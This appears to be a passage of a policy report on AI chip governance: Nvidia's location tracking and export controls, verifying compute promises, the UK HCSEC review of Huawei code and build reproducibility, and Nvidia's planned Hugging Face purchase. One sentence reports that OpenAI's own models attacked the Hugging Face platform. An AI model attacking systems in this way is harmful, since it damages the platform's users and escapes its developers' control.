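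On 30 November 2026 Nvidia made the tool compulsory for "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States, which must use it to confirm the identity and location of their chips in Commerce Department audits. Nvidia will also visit customers after delivery to check that the chips are still there. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that approved countries have tens of millions of its GPUs in service, so the tool covers perhaps half a percent of them, though the larger figure may include chips that are not subject to any export rule.

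Nvidia has not said when the rule will start, how it will enforce it or what penalties it will impose, as TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes. It also hasn't said what happens if a neocloud's software stops reporting, which one that intends to smuggle chips would want to know.

Nvidia earns money from the sales that such a tool might show to be illegal, which gives it a reason not to investigate closely, but it also has reasons to be strict, because it could lose access to whole countries after another smuggling scandal. Its past organisation of export compliance doesn't inspire much confidence. After questioning the company's chief executive and its top lawyer in early December, the Democratic congressman Gregory Meeks said Nvidia "had no real person in charge" of export compliance, according to Cyprus Mail's *US lawmakers question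 Nvidia’s export control oversight after lawyer interview* (2026). Nvidia had announced a new post of chief compliance officer two days before the second interview.

Nvidia supplies the keys and certificates for these checks, so an outsider can't replace it entirely, but others could do most of the remaining work. The Commerce Department or a contractor could run the landmark servers and keep the timings, so that Nvidia couldn't make a distant chip look near without forging a signature. If Nvidia runs the servers and passes on only the results, officials have to trust it about the distance as well as the keys and certificates.

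The list of chips matters even more than the servers, because a check can find a missing chip only if the chip is on the list. Freedom Bunker relays a Bloomberg report that Nvidia's disclosures to the government understated its sales to Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, by about 50,000 chips. American authorities are investigating Megaspeed over possible smuggling, and the company says it complies with export law. If the report is right, even a perfect location check based on Nvidia's list would have missed all 50,000. Officials could compare the list with records that Nvidia doesn't control, from the chips' manufacturer, server makers and customs.

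Outsiders occasionally find chips without attestation or location tracking. Lava, an Israeli security company, found 32 Nvidia B300 chips, which the United States bars from export to China, on China Telecom's network. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* explains that Lava used another of Nvidia's monitoring programs, which outsiders can often reach over the internet, sometimes without a password. Lava couldn't tell which building the chips were in, but it didn't need Nvidia to share the evidence, and it could exploit the carelessness of operators whom an official scheme might never have contacted.

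Foreign customers have the opposite worry, that the tool will reveal too much. Transformer attributes Nvidia's long resistance to tracking partly to a fear that these customers would lose trust in it and perhaps switch to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. Alphabet already tracks its own TPUs in a similar way to protect them from theft, according to two sources cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. It owns both the chips and the data centres, so it doesn't have to persuade customers to accept tracking.

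### Checking promises about AI safety

Some researchers want to use the same mechanisms to verify promises about AI. A company might promise not to train a model above a certain size, or two governments might agree to pause the largest training runs. Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist, proposed one such scheme in 2023. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they were working on, developers would keep records showing how a training run had produced those weights, and inspectors would compare the two. Governments would also have to monitor the supply of chips, so that nobody could secretly collect enough to train a large model.

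Location checks help mainly with this last part. A group of $N$ chips, each doing $r$ operations a second, needs at least

$$T = \frac{C}{Nr}$$

seconds for a training run of $C$ operations. An H100 does about $10^{15}$ operations a second at 16-bit precision. For a run of $10^{26}$ operations, 1,000 such chips would need more than three years, even if they never wasted a cycle, while 100,000 would need about 12 days. Inspectors who know where the large clusters are can therefore ignore the small ones for most purposes. But if smugglers really have moved 450,000 chips into China, there are already enough untracked chips for many such runs, although they are probably spread among many owners.

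Counting chips doesn't show what they compute. To show that a cluster is serving customers and not training a new model, an operator would need attestation of the software, and inspectors would need to understand that software well enough to know what it could do. Nvidia's current attestation reports identify its firmware and driver but not the customer's model or the purpose of the calculation, so someone would have to add measurements for those. Cankaya's method of re-running a sample of past work and comparing the results bit for bit could supply some of the missing evidence, and it can run on hardware that the inspectors choose.

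I think these mechanisms are most promising within one country or between allies. A US regulator that distrusts an AI company may trust Nvidia's keys well enough, since the AI company can't easily forge them. An agreement between the United States and China would be much harder, because China would have to accept signatures from a company that its own regulator has accused of hiding functions. The United States would face the same difficulty with Huawei's chips. Each side could bring its own sealed measuring equipment, but would then have to convince the other that the equipment did not steal secrets, which would be hard to prove.

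The Chip Security Act would let the government locate a chip but not disable it, so officials could detect a broken promise without being able to stop it. Foster plans to propose a stronger measure in 2027 that would require each advanced chip to verify a licence before connecting. The authorities could then enforce a pause by declining to renew licences. This would also give the chips the remote off switch that China accused Nvidia of building into the H20.

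## Huawei's Ascend platform and what the examination of Huawei's source code showed

Huawei makes the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's platform. It designs the Ascend accelerators and most of the software that runs on them, trains its own Pangu models, and rents all of these out through its cloud. There is little public evidence about how carefully Huawei builds this software, but a good deal about the software in its older telecoms equipment, such as mobile base stations. From 2010, experts working under British government supervision read that equipment's source code, and the government published their main findings until 2021. The work did not involve AI, but the experts had to establish whether the code they were reading was the code customers ran, and anyone who examines Ascend will have to do the same.

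### The platform in late 2026

Huawei sells Ascend chips in "super-nodes", which connect hundreds of chips closely enough to work like one computer. In September 2026 the company said it had deployed more than 1,000 super-nodes built with its 910C chip, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). The progress of the newer Ascend 950 is harder to judge. Huawei's largest design links 8,192 of these chips, but the machine it showed in July had 1,024. Huawei has claimed large-scale commercial use, but Tom's Hardware could not tell which version it meant (*Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*). Huawei also admits that it can't make enough chips to meet Chinese demand.

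Earlier Ascend chips applied one instruction to many numbers at once. The 950 can also run separate threads, as Nvidia's chips do, and Tom's Hardware suspects that this requires major changes to the software. If so, a model's test results on the 910C are weak evidence of how it will behave on the 950, even with the same weights.

CANN, the layer between framework and chip, is now largely public. 钛媒体's *昇腾950超节点真机首展，专为万亿级大模型训练与高并发推理设计* (2026) reported in July that the CANN community had published more than 12.44 million lines of code in 67 projects. Huawei's CANN licence, which covers at least some of this code, allows it to be used and changed only for systems with Huawei's AI processors. Under these terms, an auditor can read a kernel but would need permission to adapt it to a rival's chip and compare the results.

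Huawei released the MindSpore framework in 2020 under the Apache 2.0 licence. MindSpore can run a model one operation at a time, which makes debugging easier, or compile the whole model first, which makes it run faster. As with Google's XLA, a numerical fault in the compiled version may disappear when the model runs one operation at a time. Developers do not have to use MindSpore, because CANN also supports PyTorch and Triton, a language for writing kernels, according to TechRadar's *Huawei debuts its Atlas 950 AI SuperPoD at MWC 2026* (2026).

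The Pangu models are the best evidence that Ascend can handle large-scale training. Huawei trained Pangu Pro MoE, which has 72 billion weights, on about 4,000 Ascend chips and published the weights in 2025 under its own licence. Another Chinese company, Zhipu, said in January 2026 that it had trained its image generator GLM-Image on Ascend with MindSpore.

DeepSeek's models also run on Ascend. 腾讯科技's *华为AI芯片来时的路* (2026), which draws on an admiring book about the chips, says Huawei's cloud deployed more than 3,000 Ascend 910B chips within three days when demand for DeepSeek surged in early 2025. It adds that DeepSeek's V4 technical report names both Nvidia GPUs and Ascend chips, though this does not show how much of the training ran on each.

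| Layer | What outsiders can examine | What they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Pangu models | Weights of the published models | Training data, weights of the other models |
| MindSpore | Source code | Little |
| CANN | Much of the source code, including the compiler's intermediate representation | Any parts that Huawei supplies only as finished packages |
| Driver and firmware | Behaviour in tests | Source code |
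| Ascend chip | Answers to test calculations | The design |

As with Nvidia's driver modules, customers who install the finished CANN packages have to trust that they match the published code.

### Who ran the examination in Britain

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 under an agreement between Huawei and the British government. Huawei owned and funded the centre, according to Capacity Media's *Huawei claims ‘largest global cyber security centre’ in bid to reassure industry*. On paper, this is a worse conflict of interest than the one at Nvidia's inspection lab, because a Huawei subsidiary was judging Huawei's products.

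In practice the government had most of the control. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, led the appointment of senior staff. The roughly 39 permanent employees needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, made the final decision on which products they examined.

From 2014 an oversight board checked the centre's competence and independence. The head of the NCSC chaired it and a senior Huawei executive was deputy chair. Other members came from Huawei, government departments and telecoms operators. The board worked by consensus, but GCHQ could settle disagreements. The government also paid Ernst & Young to audit the centre's independence every year.

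*Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) states that in 2020 Huawei delivered six of nine requested pieces of hardware late, and that a contractual matter limited the NCSC's choice of products. The board concluded that the centre had nevertheless remained independent and effective.

The examiners had far more access than outsiders have to any AI platform described so far. Huawei supplied source code and equipment, and its headquarters approved the examiners' building to hold all of its source code. The staff could set up working copies of several operators' networks at once. When they found a fault, they normally told the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020*, they could delay giving Huawei the details if a fault was serious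 enough to matter nationally, and they did so in 2019. An inspector who answered only to Huawei would have found it very hard to do this.

### Why reading the code was not enough

Suppose the examiners read a program that copies an incoming message into a space of 64 bytes. It correctly copies byte number $n$, counting from zero, only if $n < 64$. But Huawei's build computer has an older copy of the file with the same version number, in which the condition is $n \le 64$. The shipped program can write one byte too many, which an attacker may be able to exploit. Customers are then running a faulty version of the code the examiners approved, although nobody has tried to deceive anyone.

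The example is invented, but the centre did find components that seemed to be the same version but differed significantly. In 2011 it first tried to match source code to shipped programs, and it failed because a Huawei team had been sending it only part of the code. Huawei appears to have supplied the full code for its British products since 2017.

A reproducible build prevents this problem. It takes four steps:

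1. The maker hands over the exact source code of one release, with a record of every tool, version and setting it used to compile it.
2. The examiners install the same tools on a clean computer and compile the code themselves.
3. They calculate the hash of their program and the hash of the program the maker ships. If the hashes match, the two programs are the same.
4. They check that the devices in customers' networks run a program with that hash.

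A single different bit changes the hash, so the maker must first remove harmless variation. For example, many compilers write the time of compilation or the names of folders on the computer into the file. HCSEC used a looser test called binary equivalence, which allowed differences as long as somebody could explain them.

Huawei had trouble passing even this test. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* describes build computers that still contained source code from earlier jobs, along with several copies of the same tools. Some compilers could produce different programs from the same code.

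A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the examiners are 95 percent sure that the source code has no hidden entrance, but only 60 percent sure that the shipped program came from that code. If the two judgements are independent, the examiners can vouch for the shipped program with a confidence of

$$0.95 \times 0.60 = 0.57,$$

or 57 percent. Reading the source more carefully can never raise this above 60 percent, however good the readers are. Better build records can.

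The Strategist's *Huawei* argued that much of the centre's testing might be irrelevant to the equipment in British networks unless the source code it examined matched the software running on that equipment. That goes too far for the faults the centre found, because Huawei had to repair many of them in working networks. The argument is much stronger for faults the centre did not find, because clean source code is little evidence about a program that may have been built from different code.

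Even a perfect match doesn't rule out a tampered compiler. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained in a 1984 lecture how such a compiler could add a secret entrance to the programs it compiles. It could also add the tampering to new versions of itself, leaving no trace in any source code. If examiners used the same compiler as the maker, they would get a matching program with the same secret entrance.

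David A. Wheeler, a computer scientist, later developed a check that uses a second, unrelated compiler. Let $s$ be the source code of the suspect compiler $A$, and let $T$ be the other compiler. The examiners compile $s$ with each of them:

$$A_1 = A(s), \qquad T_1 = T(s).$$

The two results usually differ as files, because $A$ and $T$ translate in different ways. But both are versions of the same compiler and should behave identically. The examiners therefore use each one to compile $s$ again. If nobody has tampered with either compiler and the process involves no random choices, then

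$$A_1(s) = T_1(s)$$

down to the last bit. A mismatch reveals a problem but not which compiler caused it. For Ascend, the check would require the complete source of Huawei's compiler, which was not part of the company's 2025 promise to open CANN.

### What the oversight board reported

| Report | Products examined in the previous year | Source matched to shipped program | Huawei's progress |
|---|---|---|---|
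| 2018 | 27 | One product | Repeated shortfalls in engineering |
| 2019 | 39 | One of four pilot products, in a version no operator could use | "No material progress" |
| 2020 | 42 | Eight builds | Limited |
| 2021 | 24 | Eight builds | Known faults mostly fixed, but "no overall improvement" in quality |

According to Commsrisk, a telecoms news site, the 2018 report offered only limited assurance because the examiners could not trace the source code to the programs operators used. ISPreview's *Gov Report Warns UK Telecoms May Face Security Risk from Huawei* (2018) quotes the NCSC as "less confident" that it could provide long-term assurance.

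In 2018 the centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to operators. Many were basic, such as default passwords and memory errors in parts of the software that outsiders could reach. The number rose significantly in 2019, which the NCSC attributed to better examination and a few badly written components rather than a decline in Huawei's work. Such counts are a poor measure of quality because a centre that improves its tools will find more faults in the same code.

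The most serious case in the 2020 report involved equipment for fixed-line networks. The centre found critical vulnerabilities that network users could reach, and operators had to take emergency measures. Huawei fixed the vulnerabilities on time but added a command that switched off some of the product's other protections. Reviewing each fix separately would have missed the wider problem that Huawei's process let such a command through.

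Huawei also used an old operating system from another company, which was about to end normal support for it. A flaw in any one process in that system could expose all the others. By the end of 2019, Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced 17 percent of the affected circuit boards. They did the same for another 35 percent in 2020, and 23 percent reached the end of their supported life. The remaining 25 percent still had to be dealt with. The oversight board called this progress remarkable during a pandemic. Huawei fixed every vulnerability that the centre reported in 2020.

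These repairs are good evidence that the arrangement worked, because an expert body with access and official backing got specific faults fixed. It was much less successful at changing how Huawei wrote software. Even the eight matched builds in the 2020 report came from a special project for Britain instead of Huawei's normal process, so the NCSC doubted that they would last. Outsiders can't tell whether the NCSC was right because the government has published no report since 2021, according to Total Telecom's *concerns raised over government transparency relating to huawei*.

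### Poor engineering and state interference

The 2019 and 2020 reports both say that the NCSC did not believe the defects resulted from interference by the Chinese state. It blamed poor engineering and warned that many kinds of attacker could exploit the defects. It knew of no case in Britain in which anyone had used the vulnerabilities described in the 2020 report.

This is an important finding in Huawei's favour, but it covers only the defects the centre identified. Someone planting a backdoor would probably disguise it as an ordinary mistake, which would be hard to notice among several hundred real ones. Messy software therefore makes accusations of sabotage harder to prove or refute.

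In 2018 Huawei publicly thanked the board, acknowledged "some areas for improvement" and promised to address them, according to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *UK government report criticises Huaweis product security*. It had privately rejected many of the same findings when the centre raised them in 2016. Huawei later pledged \$2 billion over five years to improve its software engineering. The board called this a proposed budget for activities that Huawei had yet to specify, and a year later still had not seen a credible plan.

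Huawei could not easily dismiss the criticism as a political attack, because its own executives sat on the board that unanimously agreed on the 2019, 2020 and 2021 reports.

In July 2020 the British government decided to remove Huawei from the country's 5G networks by 2027, following new American export rules rather than the discovery of a backdoor. The rules forced Huawei to replace American components, and the NCSC feared that it and the centre could no longer provide enough assurance for some of the changed products. Ten years of experience with Huawei's equipment became less useful when the parts changed, and the centre expected to need more hardware specialists. An auditor of Ascend would face the same problem each time Huawei changed its chip design or supplier.

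### What would carry over to an AI platform

Source access would be easier to arrange for Ascend than it was for base stations, because Huawei has published much of CANN. But reading 12.44 million lines would take about 41,000 hours at 300 lines an hour, which is a brisk pace for careful review. A staff of 39 would need roughly seven months if they did nothing else, and much of the code would have changed by then. HCSEC dealt with the size of Huawei's products by developing tools that scanned all the code, so that its experts could concentrate on the suspicious parts. An AI centre could do the same, but it would still need private access to the driver and firmware.

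Build checks carry over almost unchanged. If Huawei published a reproducible build for each CANN package, any skilled customer could confirm that the package came from the public code. This is probably the cheapest improvement the company could make, though HCSEC's experience suggests that a maker with untidy build systems would first need years to clean them up.

The permanent staff may have been the most valuable part of the British arrangement and would take the longest to copy. A consultant hired for a few weeks can find faults, but is less likely to notice that the same kind of fault has returned three years later. HCSEC's staff came to know Huawei's products so well that the NCSC could, in an emergency, tell Huawei how to repair them.

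Their methods would miss much of what matters in AI. Confirming that a build matches its source code does not show that the kernels compute the right numbers, which requires tests on the chips. Model weights have no source code that an expert can read for mistakes. The nearest equivalent to rebuilding them would be to repeat the training, which for Pangu Pro MoE would require thousands of chips and would be unlikely to reproduce the weights exactly unless Huawei had planned for it from the start.

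AI software also changes too quickly for the British timetable, under which the centre aimed to examine every relevant product at least once every two years. Anthropic ran one of its models with the TPU compiler fault for nine or ten days, so an examiner on that schedule would almost certainly have missed it. A centre of experts could instead check that the company tests its live service continuously and acts on the results.

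### Countries that are offered a whole stack

Most countries make neither advanced AI chips nor the software that runs on them, and the United States and Huawei now offer these countries complete platforms. The American AI Exports Program began in October 2025 (Edwards, 2026, *Commerce Dept Solicits Proposals for AI Exports Program*). Groups of companies propose packages, and the Commerce Department selects those it considers to be in the national interest.

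Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program* lists the layers a full package must contain: hardware, data systems, models, security measures and applications. The U.S. Department of Commerce presumes that a package has enough American content if at least 51 percent of the hardware layer, by value, comes from the United States. Foreign companies can take part unless they are in a "country of concern", currently China, or controlled by someone there. Groups formed for a single deal need to supply only the layers it requires, according to the department's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026). Approved groups may get faster review of export licences, access to federal credit and help from American diplomats.

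Commerce announced in November 2026 that it had chosen the first 33 packages and would accept applications for specific sales from 30 November, according to 财联社's *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (2026). In the same week it tightened its controls on AI chips. A new rule restricts sales to third-party data centres in countries under arms embargoes and requires licences for five more countries, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

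Commerce also considers each package's cybersecurity, its likely end use and the risk of breaking export controls. These conditions are sensible, but they mostly protect the United States from diversion and the system from attackers. None of the criteria Mondaq lists gives the buyer a right to examine closed software or repeat the safety tests. Each standing group has an "anchor member" that leads it and submits the proposal. A buyer would do well to have the contract make that company responsible for faults in every layer, including the layers other members supply.

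Huawei opened its Ascend 950 cloud service to overseas customers on 30 November 2026, the date Commerce had set for its applications, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). Renting is easier for customers than buying a super-node, and renting out chips suits a company with too few to sell. But customers who rent have less to examine, because the driver and firmware stay on Huawei's machines, where Huawei can update them. Customers would need attestation to know which versions were running, and a matched build to know what those versions contained.

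Importing countries need evidence about American stacks as well as Chinese ones. China needed such evidence when it questioned Nvidia about the H20, but it had no centre like the one in Banbury to examine the chip's firmware. Britain got its centre because Huawei badly wanted to sell to large British operators and the government had intelligence staff who could supervise the work. A country that rents a few hundred chips has neither that bargaining power nor such staff.

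Several small countries could share a centre if the supplier sold them all the same version. But even within Britain, HCSEC had to analyse five versions of Huawei's 5G base station for four operators in 2019, and it saw no evidence for Huawei's claim that they came from a global product line.

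## Nvidia's planned purchase of Hugging Face and the use of competition law

A country or company that can't afford a whole stack can still download an open model and run it on whatever chips it has. The usual place to find one is Hugging Face, which supports chips from many makers. On 3 September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for \$12,930,300,000. About \$11.9 billion will go to Hugging Face's investors and up to about \$1 billion, in shares, to employees who join Nvidia, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Edges Down On DOJ Interest In $12.9 Billion Hugging Face*. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

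According to Nvidia, more than 18 million people use Hugging Face to share over 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 1 million applications. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had attacked the platform (Fortune, 2026).

In the announcement, Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promised that Hugging Face would remain open to models from every developer. He said users would choose their own frameworks, clouds and chips, and nobody would need Nvidia hardware to build on the platform or deploy models through it. He also wrote that Nvidia could help improve the platform's safety and model evaluation, but gave no details.

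### What a chip seller could change on the platform

Hugging Face can delete models that break its rules, though people keep the copies they have already downloaded. For example, it removed a modified version of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 for violating its content policy. According to Qazinform's *Download AI models before it's too late*, the cybersecurity publication Hive Security described the case in October 2026 and stressed that nothing linked the decision to Nvidia. An owner that sells chips could apply the rules more strictly to models or tools that help its rivals. It could also rank models optimised for its own chips higher in search results, as one blogger warned in August. Outsiders would probably notice a deleted model quickly, but a small bias in the ranking could go unnoticed for years.

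The file formats matter because a model file can do harm while it is loading, before anyone uses the model. PyTorch's older format relies on pickle, a Python format that contains instructions for rebuilding an object. An attacker can add an instruction that opens a connection to the attacker's server, and the user's computer will carry it out unless the loading program blocks it.

Hugging Face developed a safer format called safetensors. The file starts with eight bytes that give the length of a header. The header lists each block of weights with its number format, its dimensions and its position in the file, and everything after it is plain numbers. A block of 4,000 by 4,000 weights in a 16-bit format must take up exactly

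$$4{,}000 \times 4{,}000 \times 2 = 32{,}000{,}000 \text{ bytes},$$

so the loading program can reject a file in which the positions and dimensions disagree. It never has to execute anything from the file. Nvidia would gain little by making this format less safe, and since the format is open, other companies could continue to use it without Hugging Face.

Hugging Face's libraries are a more realistic concern. Many developers load models with its Transformers library, and it also distributes ready-made kernels for several makers' chips. Commenters quoted by The Indian Express (2026) pointed out that Nvidia could make models on the platform run fastest on its own hardware. For safety, the order in which engineers fix faults matters more than how fast models run. If they fixed a silent numerical error within two days on Nvidia chips but took two months on AMD's, AMD's customers would get wrong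 answers for longer, even though their chips were no worse. AMD could repair its own copy of the open-source code. Outsiders could compare how long bug reports stayed open for each company's chips, and a large gap would be fairly good evidence of favouritism.

Hugging Face scans uploaded files for malware and flags suspicious instructions in pickle files. The scans are useful but far from complete. In 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found two malicious models that the platform had not flagged, partly because their creators had used an unusual compression format. Scanning is the platform safety function that more money could most easily improve, and Nvidia has much more to spend than Hugging Face. Nvidia also has no obvious commercial reason to weaken the scans, since malware would harm its own customers too.

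Model documentation depends mostly on uploaders, who write a "model card" that should describe the training data, intended uses, known weaknesses and test results. Hugging Face supplies the template. If Nvidia becomes the owner, it could ask uploaders to state the serving software, number format and accelerator they used in their tests, which researchers seldom report. It could also offer these fields only for its own products. There is no evidence so far that it plans to do either.

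Public evaluations give the platform's owner more influence. From 2023 to 2025 Hugging Face ran the Open LLM Leaderboard, which tested thousands of open models in the same way and ranked them. Early on, users noticed that Meta's largest LLaMA model scored about 49 percent on a well-known knowledge test, although its published score was about 64 percent. The weights and questions were the same, but the two testing programs presented the questions and read the answers differently. Whoever runs such a ranking makes dozens of these choices. Nvidia could run every test on its own GPUs with kernels tuned for them, and the results would then be weak evidence of how the same models perform on AMD or Ascend chips. This problem would hardly be new, however, because Hugging Face already used Nvidia GPUs for its leaderboard when it was independent.

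### Whether favouring its own chips would pay

Suppose worse support for other chips would lead $u$ companies to leave the platform and $c$ customers to buy Nvidia chips instead of a rival's. If the yearly profit on each is $m_u$ and $m_c$, favouritism pays when

$$c\,m_c > u\,m_u.$$

Hugging Face's own profits would probably not restrain Nvidia much, since the company has said it is only nearing profitability, according to Fortune (2026). Profits from chip sales could also outweigh the loss of platform customers. More than 200,000 companies use Hugging Face. In an example with invented figures, if 2,000 companies worth \$5,000 a year each left, Nvidia would lose \$10 million. If ten customers each bought \$5 million of Nvidia chips at a 70 percent profit, it would gain \$35 million.

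Nvidia's chip profits might discourage it from using Hugging Face to disadvantage rival chipmakers. Nvidia already sells most of the world's AI accelerators, which leaves few customers to win from rivals, and people who download open models often buy Nvidia hardware to run them. If developers lost confidence in the platform and moved elsewhere, Nvidia would lose much of what it had paid for. Hugging Face's executives said in January that its strength came from neutrality, according to Gizmodo. Open discrimination therefore looks unlikely, but neglect of rivals' chips is more plausible because nobody has to order it. An Nvidia engineer with two bug reports to fix will naturally start with the one that affects Nvidia's chips.

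Rivals may also leave Hugging Face even if Nvidia keeps every promise. Chip designers use Hugging Face to test and optimise models for their hardware, and The Indian Express expects them to be less willing to rely on it under Nvidia's ownership. Hugging Face also sells collaboration tools to chipmakers, according to UA.News' *US DOJ reviews Nvidia’s $12.9bn Hugging Face deal*. AMD would have good reason not to discuss an unreleased chip with Nvidia employees. OpenAI similarly announced in September that it would withdraw its models from the coding tool Cursor after SpaceX bought Cursor's parent company. If chipmakers left Hugging Face, fewer people would test open models on their hardware.

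### The Justice Department's inquiry

On 28 October 2026 Reuters reported that the US Justice Department was asking how the purchase would affect competition. The report, carried by NDTV, cites two people familiar with the matter. Officials asked whether Nvidia would capture "a fundamental distribution point for AI", how it might use the platform to harm rivals, and who Hugging Face's competitors are.

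The usual measure of concentration is no help with these questions. When two companies with shares $a$ and $b$ of the same market merge, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index rises by

$$(a+b)^2 - a^2 - b^2 = 2ab.$$

Hugging Face sells no accelerators, so $b$ is zero and the index for accelerators doesn't change. The concern is that Nvidia would control something its rivals need to reach customers.

The questions come during an investigation of Nvidia's conduct that began under President Biden. Reuters reports that the investigation is still active and covers several earlier deals, although The Indian Express wrote in September that it seemed to have made no progress.

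In December 2025, Nvidia bought SchedMD, which develops Slurm, open-source software that decides which jobs run on which machines in a supercomputer. AI specialists worried about losing access to Slurm, and Nvidia promised to keep it open and supported. Nvidia also bought Run:ai, whose software helps companies share their AI chips between tasks. It released Run:ai's scheduler as open source in 2025, which is some evidence that it can own such software without closing it. However, an open-source program can still favour one company's chips if that company's engineers do most of the maintenance.

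In December 2025 Nvidia paid about \$20 billion to license the chip startup Groq's technology and hire its top executives, without buying the company. Officials are reportedly examining whether Nvidia structured the deal this way to avoid a merger review (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). They have also explored whether Nvidia offered larger allocations of scarce AI chips to customers who also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors. If it did, some customers may have bought more of their system from Nvidia than they wanted, leaving them with fewer independent parts to compare when something went wrong.

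Reuters notes that government investigations are not evidence of wrongdoing and don't necessarily lead to lawsuits. The department declined to comment, and by early December it had not announced a decision on the purchase.

No European authority appears to have opened a formal review. The EU normally reviews a merger only if the companies' sales are large enough, and Hugging Face's may not be, because it gives much of its service away. Smaller deals can still be reviewed. In 2024 the European Commission examined Nvidia's \$700 million purchase of Run:ai, which fell below the usual threshold, because Italy's competition authority asked it to, according to Profit by Pakistan Today's *Nvidia’s $700 million Run:ai acquisition faces EU antitrust scrutiny* (2024). The Commission warned that the deal threatened to affect competition significantly, then approved it without conditions that December.

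### The longer dispute over CUDA

Competition authorities were interested in Nvidia's software well before the company tried to buy Hugging Face. Their main worry is that customers who have written programs for CUDA can't easily run them on another company's chips.

The licence clause against translation adds to this difficulty. Developers may still rewrite or recompile their own source code for another chip, and AMD offers a tool that converts much of it automatically. But if a program has already been compiled with Nvidia's tools, the clause forbids reverse-engineering it to run on a rival's hardware. An auditor given only the compiled program, because the vendor wanted to keep the source code private, would therefore have trouble checking whether it gave the same answers on an AMD chip. European law protects some decompiling that is necessary to make programs work together, so a court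 there might not enforce the clause in full.

French investigators raided Nvidia's local offices in September 2023. The French competition authority's 2024 report on generative AI listed "the risk of abuse by chip suppliers" first among the dangers and mentioned CUDA in that context, according to heise's *France wants to take action against Nvidia's AI dominance*. The authority was also concerned about Nvidia's investments in cloud companies that buy its chips, such as CoreWeave. *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power* (Kirkwood, 2025), a survey of the cases, says the authority found that Nvidia was likely abusing its dominance. That claim goes further than the report's warning about risks, and the authority has not ruled on Nvidia's conduct.

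In July 2026 the French competition authority's chief investigator said the investigation was nearly over. According to Reuters' *French competition authority's Nvidia probe nearing end*, his team must first decide whether to issue a statement of objections, a formal accusation that Nvidia could contest. A separate panel would then judge the case. It could fine Nvidia up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover, order it to change its behaviour or accept binding commitments instead, according to The Next Web's *France’s antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says* (2026).

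China's case concerns Nvidia's purchase of the Israeli networking company Mellanox, not CUDA. Nvidia bought Mellanox for about \$7 billion in 2020, and China approved the purchase on seven conditions, two of them secret. In September 2025 Chinese authorities made a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken these conditions and the country's antitrust law. Nvidia said in a regulatory filing that the finding concerned its compliance with American export controls. If so, Nvidia could not have satisfied both governments. Kirkwood wrote in December 2025 that China had dropped the case after a trade agreement. A year later, Korea JoongAng Daily's *Huang confirms Nvidia's 'nonpublic' deal with China* described the finding without mentioning a withdrawal, so the status of the case is unclear.

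| Authority | Subject | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| US Justice Department | Nvidia's sales practices, investments and earlier deals | Investigation continuing in October 2026 |
| US Justice Department | Purchase of Hugging Face | Asking about effects on competition, with no decision announced |
| French competition authority | CUDA and investments in cloud companies | Investigation nearly over in July 2026, with no charges reported since |
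| European Commission | Market for GPUs | Informal collection of views since 2023 |
| UK Competition and Markets Authority | AI chips and partnerships between large companies | Monitoring, with no formal action by December 2025 |
| China | Conditions on the Mellanox purchase | Preliminary finding against Nvidia, with conflicting accounts of what followed |

Nvidia answers that it follows competition rules and wins on the merits of its technology. When it bought Run:ai, it said it would help customers choose what "works best for them". Much of this is true. Nvidia has improved CUDA for nearly twenty years, and a customer who needs reliable libraries today may well find none better. But the best option for a customer also depends on what they have already bought.

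Suppose, using invented figures, that a company spends \$10 million a year on Nvidia computing and a rival offers the same capacity for \$8 million. Rewriting the software would cost \$1.5 million, which the company would recover in nine months. Repeating its safety tests on the new platform would cost another \$1 million, so it would need 15 months to break even. Good safety practice therefore makes leaving Nvidia more expensive, and a company that skipped the tests could switch sooner. Shared test suites that run on every platform would reduce the cost of retesting without lowering the standard.

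### How far competition law can serve safety

The test in American merger law is whether a purchase may substantially lessen competition. At their 2024 summit on AI, competition authorities likewise said they wanted to keep markets "open, fair and contestable", according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Competition guiding principles*. G7 authorities met in Paris on 4 December 2026 to discuss the key inputs into AI (Autorité de la concurrence's *G7 French Presidency hosts Competition Summit regarding key inputs into Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). An official who applied these tests to Hugging Face would check whether AMD's kernels were treated fairly on the platform, but someone else would have to check whether they multiplied matrices correctly. An authority could therefore apply the law correctly and still approve a merger that made software less safe, or block one that would have made it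 safer.

Competition law can still preserve things that safety work needs. Testers need a second platform for comparison, like the CPU that helped Anthropic trace the TPU compiler fault, and they would have fewer options if rival chips disappeared or became much harder to use. An authority that approved the purchase could also require Hugging Face to treat bug reports equally, publish its reasons for removing models, and keep rivals' confidential information away from Nvidia's chip designers. Authorities usually impose such conditions to keep competition fair, but the conditions would also help outside evaluators.

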